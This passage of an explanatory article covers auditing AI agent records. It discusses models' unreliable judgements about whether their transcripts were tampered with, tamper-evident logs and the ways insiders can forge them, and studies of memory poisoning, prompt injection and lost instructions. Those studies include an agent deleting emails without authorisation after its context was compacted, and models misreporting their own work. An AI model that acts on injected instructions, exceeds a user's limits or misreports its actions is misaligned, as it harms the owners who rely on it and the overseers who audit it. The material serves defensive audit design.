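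The researchers also tried asking, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Qwen3-14B denied tampering in practically every case, whether or not it had occurred, so its gap, which had been the largest with the first question, fell to zero. Two other Qwen models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, also had no gap, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had gaps of 24.1 and 26.6 points. The owner of the purchasing agent would naturally ask this second question, since it is about what happened to the record, but a Qwen model's answer would not help the owner tell whether the record had been altered.

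When the models disowned a reply, they seem to have been judging whether it was acceptable rather than who wrote it, which may explain why the two questions produced such different results. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 6,767 rejections by the reason given. Llama models mostly cited their policies, Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols, and Qwen models mostly said they hadn't intended the reply.

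To test this, Nguyen and colleagues altered the weights of six models so that they could no longer use the single direction in their activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had earlier identified this direction and found that removing it largely stops a model from refusing. After the change, the recognition gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six models, including Qwen3-14B, where it had been 74 points.

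A control that removed random directions instead also narrowed the gap in four of the models. In Qwen3-14B, it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did, so the evidence from that model is ambiguous. The result for Gemma-3-27B is clearer. On the full set of requests, removing the refusal direction cut its gap from 13.1 points to 2.4, while removing a random direction raised it to 17.6 on average. Refusal therefore accounts for much of the signal, though probably not all of it in every model.

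A further test replaced the harmful opening with a harmless one of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis. The gap disappeared for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which fits the idea that they had been reacting to harm. For Gemma-3-27B it grew to 34.2 points. Gemma was evidently responding to something other than harm, but that could have been the mismatch between the passage and the user's question. A forged payment to a supplier would be neither harmful in this sense nor off topic, so a model could not rely on either cue to detect it.

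The correct answer to the first question is also somewhat unclear, because the attacker wrote only the opening and the model generated the rest. A model's report that it meant the reply is wrong about the opening but arguably right about the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer more accurately, but whether training can produce reliable reports is a separate question.

### A planted intention

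These experiments leave open whether a model ever checks a turn against what it had been about to say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models by altering their internal states. The model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. (Nguyen and colleagues took their first question from this experiment.)

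Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern representing the concept of bread to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intended, and in the examples it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey compared adding the matching pattern before the forced answer with two controls. One added the pattern for a different word, to check that the effect depended on a match with the forced answer. The other added the matching pattern only after the forced answer, and this did not make the model accept the word. The model was therefore drawing on its internal state from before the answer, not just on how well the word suited the visible text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study.

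This experiment is the best evidence that a model can compare an output with an earlier intention. It covers only single words in an artificial set-up, and Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The experiment also shows that the check can be manipulated, since Opus 4.1 accepted as its own a word it had never chosen.

An agent auditing an old run also has no stored copy of its earlier intentions and can only recompute them from the text it is now given. If compaction has removed the text that led to a turn, or someone has edited it, the model will compare the turn with an intention it never had. A forger might achieve with text what Lindsey achieved with activations, by adding an earlier model turn that says "I'll prepare the transfer now". Such a turn would be easy to add to a forged payment, though the experiment didn't test this.

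### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already had a successor when Wang and colleagues published their results, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have followed. The published rates may not apply to these later models, and improvement may not be steady. On software transcripts, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 with the plain question and better with the detailed one.

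Wang and colleagues urge developers to measure prefill awareness before they release a model. System cards, the reports in which developers publish such evaluations, are therefore the first place to look for newer figures. To be useful for an audit, a figure should cover complete earlier turns and come with a false-alarm rate. Newer Claude models reject a prefilled opening, so nobody can repeat the thinking and direct-answer tests on them as Wang and colleagues ran them. Past-round tampering, which Opus 4.5 detected only 9% of the time, is still possible.

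### What a flag is worth

Experiments usually contain far more tampering than ordinary records do. *From Simulation to Enaction*, a 2026 paper on whether models recognise their own output, tells Llama-3.1-70B in the prompt that there is a 50% probability that researchers wrote the beginning of its response. A company that checks all of its agent's transcripts might find that only one in 1,000 is forged, and the value of a flag depends heavily on that proportion.

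Let p be the share of transcripts with tampering, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged transcript really is forged is:

P(tampered | flag) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Take Opus 4.5's best detection rate with the standard question, 35%, and let p be one in 1,000. The false-alarm rate is harder to fix. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, but with a limited number of trials that doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Assume one untampered trial for each of its 652 questions. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 0.46% would still have a 5% chance of getting through 652 trials without an error, so 0.46% is a reasonable upper bound. At that rate, 100,000 transcripts would give these results:

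| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Genuine | 460 | 99,440 | 99,900 |

Only 35 of the 495 flags, or about 7%, would be correct. If the true false-alarm rate were zero, every flag would be correct. The experiment is too small to tell these two situations apart. Researchers would need about 8,600 untampered trials with no false alarms to be confident that at least half of the flags were correct.

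With the 9% detection rate for complete earlier turns, the share of flags that are correct falls to about 2%. Stronger prompting may not help either. Wang and colleagues report that with the strongest prompting, the model detected 95% of tampering with its thinking, and that balanced accuracy was 96% when the model could reason. If both figures come from the same trials, the false-alarm rate was about 3%. The model would then catch nearly every forgery but also flag about 3,000 genuine transcripts in 100,000, and only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

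The calculation changes when the owner already suspects a particular entry. Suppose other evidence suggests a 50% chance that someone forged entry 48. With a 9% detection rate and a 0.46% false-alarm rate, the answer "not me" would raise that probability to 95%. The answer "me" would lower it only to 48%, because the model also answers "me" for most forgeries.

Both results depend on error rates from questions about mugs and video games holding for an agent that sends bank transfers. The software transcripts give reason to doubt that they do. Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work there, and a "not me" from such a model would mean very little. The owner can check for this problem by asking the agent the same question about several recent runs known to be genuine, reloaded in the same way as the disputed one. If the agent denies writing those too, its answer about entry 48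 should not count as evidence.

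## Logs that reveal later tampering

A tamper-evident log stores a fingerprint of each entry's text alongside the entry. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint to check whether the text has changed since it entered the log, though the log can't prevent changes. Unlike the agent's opinion of entry 48, this check doesn't depend on style, format or the wording of the question.

### A chain of fingerprints

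A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. SHA-256, a common choice in logs for AI agents, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different value, and log designers assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same value.

A hash chain computes one value per entry, and each value also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

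Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain begins from an agreed starting value, h₀. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose the approval in entry 47 originally required a phone call, and an employee later deletes that condition. A checking program recomputes h₄₇ and gets a different value from the stored one. If the employee replaces h₄₇ as well, the stored h₄₈ no longer matches, because the harness computed it from the old h₄₇. Replacing h₄₈ moves the mismatch to h₄₉, and so on up to h₆₀.

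A short program can replace all 14 values. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of 48 microseconds to record an event in a hash chain, so rebuilding these 14 links should take less than a millisecond. The rebuilt chain is valid even though it records a false history. A chain on its own therefore exposes accidents and careless edits, but not tampering by someone who controls the whole log. To detect that tampering, the owner needs a copy of h₆₀ that the employee can't replace.

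### Checkpoints, witnesses and disposable keys

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the latest chain value and the number of entries so far. If the signing key is on the same machine as the log, whoever takes over the machine can sign a new checkpoint for a false history, so the original checkpoint has to be sent elsewhere before anyone falsifies the log. An outside party that keeps checkpoints is called a witness. The purchasing company could have its harness email a checkpoint to the company's accountant after every run. The checkpoint would take up about 100 bytes and reveal nothing about the suppliers.

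This idea is much older than AI agents. Haber and Stornetta proposed a timestamping service based on hash chains, which influenced the commercial service Surety. Surety published its latest hash value in a newspaper once a week, so anyone who wanted to change an older document undetected would have had to change the printed copies too.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) sets out what a tamper-evident log needs when nobody trusts the party keeping it. The logger returns a signed checkpoint for every new entry, and whoever submitted the entry immediately passes the checkpoint to auditors. At least one auditor has to be honest, and some auditor has to check every checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach insist on this last requirement because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody examines the log, however good the cryptography is.

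An earlier line of work tried to protect old entries by replacing keys. In 1997, Bellare and Yee called the goal forward integrity, meaning that an intruder should not be able to falsify entries made before the break-in without being detected. In the scheme that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999, the logger uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry. It then hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who steals the current key can compute later keys but can't reverse the hash function to recover earlier ones. A trusted party keeps the first key and can use it to check every code.

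Key replacement works against someone who breaks in partway through, such as a thief who gets into the purchasing agent's system with a stolen password. It fails against an administrator who copied the first key while setting up the logger. For the purchasing agent, that could be the employee who installed the logging software, and only an outside witness helps against that employee.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

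Checking an entry against a later chain value requires data about every entry in between, which is slow for a large log. It may also breach confidentiality, since a bank investigating one payment has no right to read records of the company's other business.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The logger hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single value, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, as the last value of a chain does.

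For example, a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries takes 20 rounds of pairing to reach the root. To prove that entry 47 is in the log, the logger sends the entry and 20 hashes. The investigator hashes entry 47 and combines the result with the first of these, the hash of entry 48, to get the value covering both entries. The second hash covers entries 45 and 46, the third covers entries 41 to 44, and the twentieth covers the second half of the log. After 20 combinations, the investigator has a root to compare with the one in the checkpoint. If they match, entry 47 was in the log in exactly this form when the logger issued that checkpoint.

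The proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The investigator also needs the entry's position, which determines whether each hash goes on the left or the right. With a chain, on average half of the log comes after the entry. Even if the logger sent only a 32-byte fingerprint for each of those later entries, the proof would be about 17 million bytes. Crosby and Wallach make a similar comparison for a log of 80 million entries, where a chain might need 800 MB and their prototype needed about 3 KB.

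The main contribution of "Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging" was a proof that a later checkpoint preserves the entries covered by an earlier one. Suppose a logger issues one checkpoint after three entries and another after seven. It sends an auditor five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor computes the old root from the hashes for entries 1 to 3 and the new root from all five hashes. If both roots match the signed checkpoints, the first three entries are the same in both versions, and the auditor does not need to read any of them to check this.

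### Removing the latest entries

A chain stays valid when entries are deleted from its end, so the employee could remove the payment by deleting entries 48 to 60 and leaving the first 47. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes a design for agents that work across organisations, reports this problem in a short test. The log detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. It didn't detect deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

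Cutting entries off the end of a log can be detected if the log's length is recorded somewhere the attacker can't change it, such as in a checkpoint held by a witness. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format for agent logs, recommends ending each session with a closing record that includes the number of records. But an attacker who cuts off the end removes the closing record too, and the log then looks like one from a run that crashed. Under the proposal, monitoring software adds a substitute closing record in such cases and gives crash recovery as the cause. An owner who finds one should look for other evidence of a crash.

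Ma and Tsudik proposed a remedy that doesn't need a witness during the run. Their logger merges the signature for each new entry into one running signature and replaces its key as it goes. To hide the deletion of the last entries, an intruder would need the running signature from before those entries were added, which the logger no longer has.

Anyone who controls the log and its keys can still alter entries written since the last checkpoint without being detected. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated that, for an agent producing one event per second, this gap would last 10 seconds with a checkpoint every 10 events and about 17 minutes with one every 1,000. Most of their tests used batches of 100 events. The purchasing agent's whole run has 60 entries, so at that setting it could end before any checkpoint had left the machine. A small company should therefore issue a checkpoint at the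 end of each run and, ideally, before each payment.

### Showing different logs to different readers

The company itself might have reasons to cheat. To support a refund claim, it could show its bank a log without entry 47, while showing the supplier a log that includes the approval. Each log would have a valid chain, and the company could sign checkpoints for both. Neither the bank nor the supplier could detect the deception by checking only the log it was shown.

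The bank and the supplier can compare checkpoints to find out whether the company showed them different histories. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different values prove that it did. If the numbers of entries differ, the bank and the supplier can demand a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the company can't produce if the histories conflict. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange checkpoints or that the logger publish them where everyone sees the same ones. A witness who deals with the company solves this problem only if the other readers also consult that witness.

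### Logs built for agents

Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain, Merkle trees and public checkpoints. Each event has eight fields, which cover the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources in the model's context, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. Because the proposed action and the executed command are recorded separately, an investigator can notice if the harness ran something the model hadn't proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

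The recorder chains the events and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then links each batch's root Mₜ to the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

It publishes only Rₜ, on a public blockchain, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The company keeps the content of the events and can encrypt each event with a separate key. It can then give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the rest.

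Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often verification caught each kind of tampering as they added layers of protection.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
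| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second, conflicting log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the chain detected changes at nine of ten positions. It missed only the last event, which has no later event to expose a change, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often a chain works. Merkle trees detected that change too, because the altered event no longer matched the hash stored when its batch was complete. An attacker who could also replace the stored hashes would get past this check.

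The row for a second log is the most relevant to an insider attack. In the other tests, the attacker changed the log but did not rebuild the chain. The second log was internally consistent, as an insider's rebuilt log would be, and only the public checkpoints exposed it.

The system needs little time or storage per event. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Completing a batch, which happened once every 100 events, took up to about 30 milliseconds. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

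They also found that structured events are easier to search. In a staged prompt injection, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their system only with a plain log, so the difference might have been smaller against a good commercial logging tool.

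Most companies don't need a blockchain to detect log tampering. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues' own analysis, a chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with a timestamping authority or a public log. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. The researchers did not test the cheaper options. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also proposes adding blockchain checkpoints to agents' conventional logs.

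*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that inspects an agent's tool calls before they run and can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person to review. The firewall signs each record in its log with a key specific to the agent and links the records in a SHA-256 chain. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including inspection. The paper reports no tests in which someone tampers with the log.

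The code printed in the paper suggests two weaknesses. The hash covers the record's identifier, the agent's identifier, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the decision to allow or block the call. If the released software works the same way, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" without breaking the chain. The code also looks up the previous hash in the database each time it adds a record, so if someone deletes the most recent records, the next one will link to the last record left and the chain will look complete.

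*Auditable Agents* (2026) nevertheless gives AEGIS the highest level on its evidence-integrity scale because its records are signed and chained. For the owner of the purchasing agent, it matters at least as much who holds the signing key and whether anyone outside the company holds a checkpoint.

### A draft standard and the law

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version is dated August 19, 2026 and expires on February 19, 2027. When the first version appeared in March, the IETF listed it as an individual submission that no part of the organisation had adopted. Competing drafts include *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* and *AGTP-LOG* (2026). In AGTP-LOG, the platform that runs the log signs the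 records, so an agent can't forge its own records.

Sharif's format requires a hash chain but leaves signatures optional. It allows agents with little or no verified identity to write their own logs, though Sharif concedes that this is weaker evidence and recommends an independent recorder for other agents. The format also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores only their hashes. The owner could then use the log to confirm that a copy of entry 47's message is genuine, but couldn't recover the message from the log if every copy disappeared.

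Privacy law may require a company to erase personal data from a log that is supposed to be unalterable. Sharif replaces the erased record with a marker containing the original's hash, and checking software then accepts the break in the chain. An employee could misuse this to destroy an inconvenient entry, but the marker would show that a record had been there.

The draft is presented as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires logs for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or have them developed, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide differently. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations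 that use the systems.

These duties do not apply yet. Sharif's draft gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union postponed it in an amending regulation signed on July 8, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

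None of the three articles requires logs to be tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection. An ordinary log file that its keeper could edit appears to satisfy the wording. Technical standards may eventually require more, but their delay was one reason for the postponement. Paying suppliers is not among the uses listed in Annex III, so the purchasing company probably has no logging duty under the Act.

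### Entry 47 before and after logging

Suppose entry 47 was false before it reached the log, because a colleague typed it or the harness mislabelled it. The logger hashes the words and the label together, so the chain preserves the error just as it would a correct entry. Crosby and Wallach accept that their design can't stop someone from submitting bad data. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that nobody can trust the entries a machine writes after an intruder has taken it over. Evidence of who wrote the message has to come from somewhere else, such as the author's signature.

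Now suppose that, a day after the payment, an employee inserted the approval directly before it in the log. The real run had 59 entries, and the payment was number 47. The insertion moves the payment to number 48 and changes every chain value from h₄₇ onwards. If the accountant received a checkpoint at the end of the run, the new log won't match it. If nobody outside the company has a checkpoint, the employee can rebuild the chain, and the forgery will pass verification. Adding the approval at the end of the log would be easier, because it breaks no links, but the approval would then come after the payment it was supposed to authorise.

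An agent investigating its own record can do this check well if it runs an ordinary program to compute the hashes and gets the checkpoint from the witness. Whoever rebuilt the log could have replaced a checkpoint stored beside it. A match would show that entry 47 is unchanged since the checkpoint, but not that the owner wrote it.

A valid chain also doesn't prove that the logger recorded everything. AEGIS does not record tool calls made outside the software it monitors, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. To make the recorder harder to bypass, they suggest running it in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, but they have not built this. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a system that gives each tool call a unique identifier, which an auditor can use to match the request with its record. Both ideas work only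 if the action passes through the monitored software. If the owner withdrew the approval by text message and the harness didn't log text messages, the log would omit the withdrawal and still pass every check.

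## What the software around the model has to record

A typical agent log contains the prompts, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results. Such a log can mislead even when a hash chain proves that nobody has changed it. In the purchasing agent's log, entry 12 contains the owner's rule about phoning, and entry 48 records the payment. When it made the payment, the agent was working from the summary in entry 40, which may have left out the rule. Because the rule is still in the log, a reader will probably conclude that the agent ignored it.

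Saving each request exactly as the harness sent it lets an investigator read the text behind every step, but doesn't show where that text came from. A sentence in the summary could have come from the owner or from the supplier's web page, and a recalled note could date from a different run months earlier. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

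### Eight transfers

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record every time it moves content between the stores that hold an agent's state. They identify eight such transfers.

| Transfer | What the harness does | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Adds a tool result or web page to the context | Source, trust level and hash of each passage, and the tool call that produced it |
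| Context assembly | Loads instruction files, tool descriptions and saved notes | Hashes of everything loaded, and its decisions about which notes to admit |
| Compaction | Replaces older turns with a summary | The user's constraints and the identifiers kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | Saves a note for later runs | The passages behind the note, who wrote it, and how much authority it has |
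| Consolidation | Merges saved notes | The original notes, the authority of the merged note, and any notes it replaces |
| Action | Runs a tool call | Tool, arguments, time, the passages behind the call, and the approval used, with a count of its uses |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, history, memory and server cache, and any effects that can't be undone |
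| Delegation | Passes a task to another agent | The task, sources and permissions passed on, and the result that came back |

Each record also lists identifiers and hashes for the transfer's input and output passages. An investigator can therefore work backwards from the payment through its chain of sources, known as its lineage. The record for entry 48 lists entry 40 among its inputs, and the record for entry 40 lists the 39 entries that the summary replaced, including the supplier's web page.

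The model can't be trusted to write these records. It isn't running when the harness assembles its context or restores an earlier state, and it may misreport what it read or why it acted. An agent that can write to its own log could also damage it, by mistake or by following injected instructions. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write the records to a store that the agent can't modify. The harness also attaches the source of each tool result when the result arrives, because a source named in the result's text could be false.

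Some of the facts an audit needs never appear in the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the checker wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. They also cite a study of instruction files, in which between 84% and 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Without a control, a rule such as "phone before paying" is only text for the model to follow, and no software would stop a payment made without the call. If the harness records which rules have controls, the owner can find out whether anything could have blocked the payment.

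Writing the records takes little time or space. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, seven of the eight kinds of record had median write times between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, and the eighth, compaction, took 81.6. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers would produce about half a megabyte. The full text goes in a separate store, and the records point to it. Agents that work from screenshots need far more space, because nobody can fetch an old screen again and the harness has to keep the images.

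### Instructions lost in compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent access to an inbox and asked it to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The researchers then sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions.

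The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary alone therefore can't prove that the agent obeyed the rule or that losing the rule caused a violation.

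A larger test used 15 instructions and long histories of chat, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. The researchers had built the chat and tool-use histories by joining separate conversations, which might make an early instruction look irrelevant to a summariser. But the results were only slightly better for instructions from real software projects, where no compaction method kept more than 28.6%.

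Entry 12 looks vulnerable. Most methods did worst with instructions near the start of the history, and all of them did worst with instructions about how to do a task, which roughly describes the rule about phoning. But retention reached about 90% in one setting when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, and 60 entries might be that short. The owner can't tell from these averages whether entry 40 kept the rule.

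Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small separate model reads only the user's turns and copies any standing instructions into a list, which the harness adds to every summary. This kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the instructions, depending on the setting. The list would give the owner direct evidence, because an auditor can compare it with the summary to see what compaction dropped. Shah and Kathrotia recommend making the list before any untrusted text enters the context, so that a web page can't influence it, and saving the prompt and output of whatever model later checks the summary against the list.

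The list depends on correct role labels. If the harness labels a supplier's sentence as a user turn, the small model may copy it into the list as one of the owner's standing instructions, and every later summary will repeat it.

### Notes that outlive their source

Persistent memory makes an audit harder because the text behind an action may have entered the system during a different run. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack mentioned earlier, in which a web agent saves instructions from a manipulated page and follows them on other websites. The attack succeeded in up to 32.5% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 23.4% with GPT-5.2. The success rate rose as much as eightfold when the agent had to deal with lost clicks or garbled text.

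A log of the second run would show a benign request followed by a strange action. To connect the action to the web page, the investigator needs to know which saved note the harness loaded and which page that note came from.

A single link between page and note may not be enough. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) inserted a malicious instruction into one tool result and tracked it through five memory systems while the agent carried on with ordinary tasks. Across the 93 runs that stayed within one kind of work, the share in which the agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session ranged from 14.5% to 45.7%, depending on the memory system.

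The instruction also spread, because an agent that acted on it could save an account of what it had done that included the instruction. With A-MEM, a system that stores linked notes, 60% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction got it only from the original notes, 32% from both original and later notes, and 8% only from later notes. After the researchers refined the attack, 63% of such sessions got it at least partly from later notes. Someone who traces the instruction to the original note and deletes that note may therefore leave working copies behind, unless the harness has recorded which notes each new note came from.

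The harness needs to record what it loads from memory, even if it also saves a copy of the memory. In one banking run with Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, the memory contained the malicious instruction word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned for the agent's query didn't include it. An investigator who looked only at the stored memory might blame text that the model never received in that session.

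Merging notes can remove the limits on how each one may be used. Suppose the supplier's web page gives a new bank account, and a memory system saves this as "The company pays this supplier at the new account." The note keeps the account number but makes the supplier's claim look like the company's decision. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both conversations of each pair. In one, the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorise the action in question, such as a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant.

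They tested seven ways of writing memories, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models each. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim came out looking authorised. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it kept none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems made 17.8% of the unauthorised claims look authorised, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and discarded the other 74.0%. About two thirds of the unauthorised claims that made it into memory had therefore lost their limits.

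Zhan and colleagues then gave models memories with the source removed. The models carried out 50.3% of the unauthorised actions and 49.4% of the authorised ones, so they could no longer tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the rate for unauthorised actions only to 40.5%, but also adding a separate label for the claim's authority reduced it to 2.7%.

Such labels also worked when a model had to assign them. In a complete run from conversation to action, the agent took 59 of 350 unauthorised actions without labels and none with them, and it completed 139 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them. But each label depended on the role of the message behind the claim, and user messages counted as authorised. If someone else had written entry 47, a memory based on it would still be labelled "authorised".

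### Calls that change on the way

Even an accurate record of the model's tool call may not match the command that ran. The harness passes a command through several other programs before it reaches its destination, and each may interpret quotation marks or backslashes differently. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had run on developers' Windows machines. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong command ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time.

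Someone reading the transcript sees a command and a bad result, and tends to blame the model. When the researchers had failures judged from transcripts alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half. The action record should therefore contain the call both as the model generated it and as the program received it. These figures are for shell commands, so they don't indicate how often a payment request with separate fields for account and amount would be altered on its way to the program.

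### Text that survives in the server's cache

A complete set of requests can still omit something that influenced the model. If an application abandons a line of work, it may delete the text from the history but keep using the server's old cache of intermediate results, which was computed from that text.

In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) traced the 25 changed decisions in 63 cases, mentioned earlier, to this cause. An agent had to send a sensitive document to a permitted recipient, the finance desk, but an abandoned branch of the conversation had mentioned a different recipient. The researchers gave the model the same new text, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the surviving history, so any difference in the result could only come from the cache.

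The cases combined seven open models, three ways for the text to enter the conversation and three strengths of wording. The models sometimes chose the wrong recipient with the old cache but never with the rebuilt one. In every case, the old cache had the same effect as leaving the deleted text in the prompt. When the researchers overwrote only the attacker's words with neutral ones of the same length, all 25 errors disappeared, so the text's content caused them, not its position.

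Four models made all 25 errors, and two of them failed in all nine of their cases. The other three models always chose the right recipient, although their caches also held the deleted text. Warning the models to distrust rejected content reduced errors in five of them from 25 to 14, out of 45 cases. The problem also appeared with the rollback function of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. LangGraph correctly restored the conversation, but it doesn't manage the model's cache.

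Deleted text can come back only if the application keeps a session's cache after a rollback. Many servers instead look up cached results by the exact text of the new request, which can't bring deleted text back. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. A company that runs its own model can record the cache identifier with each rollback and check that it changed. The owner of the purchasing agent probably uses a commercial API, so the harness can only record that the cache was not visible and, after a rollback, resend the whole conversation in a way that avoids the old cache.

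Delegation creates a similar gap, because one agent's log may not show what another agent knew. If the purchasing agent asks a second agent to "pay 4,800 euros to this account" but doesn't pass on the rule about phoning, the second agent's log will show that it carried out the instruction it was given. Only a record of the handover will show that the rule was lost there.

### A test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with inserted faults. They used six kinds of fault, in 20 runs each: a hidden instruction with a false source, a constraint dropped in compaction, a merged memory with too much authority, an approval reused after a rollback, a rollback that left the old cache in place, and a second agent that exceeded its permissions. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common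 standard for monitoring software.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Most of the benefit came from simple comparisons of hashes, identifiers and labels. Without a model, the system missed only constraints that the summary had reworded while keeping every identifier.

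The researchers also removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without lineage, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Without the approval and cache identifiers it fell to 65.0%, and without the record of what each rewrite changed it fell to 83.3%. These losses of 60, 40 and 18 runs add up to the 118 traced with complete records, so each fault seems to have been traceable through only one group of fields.

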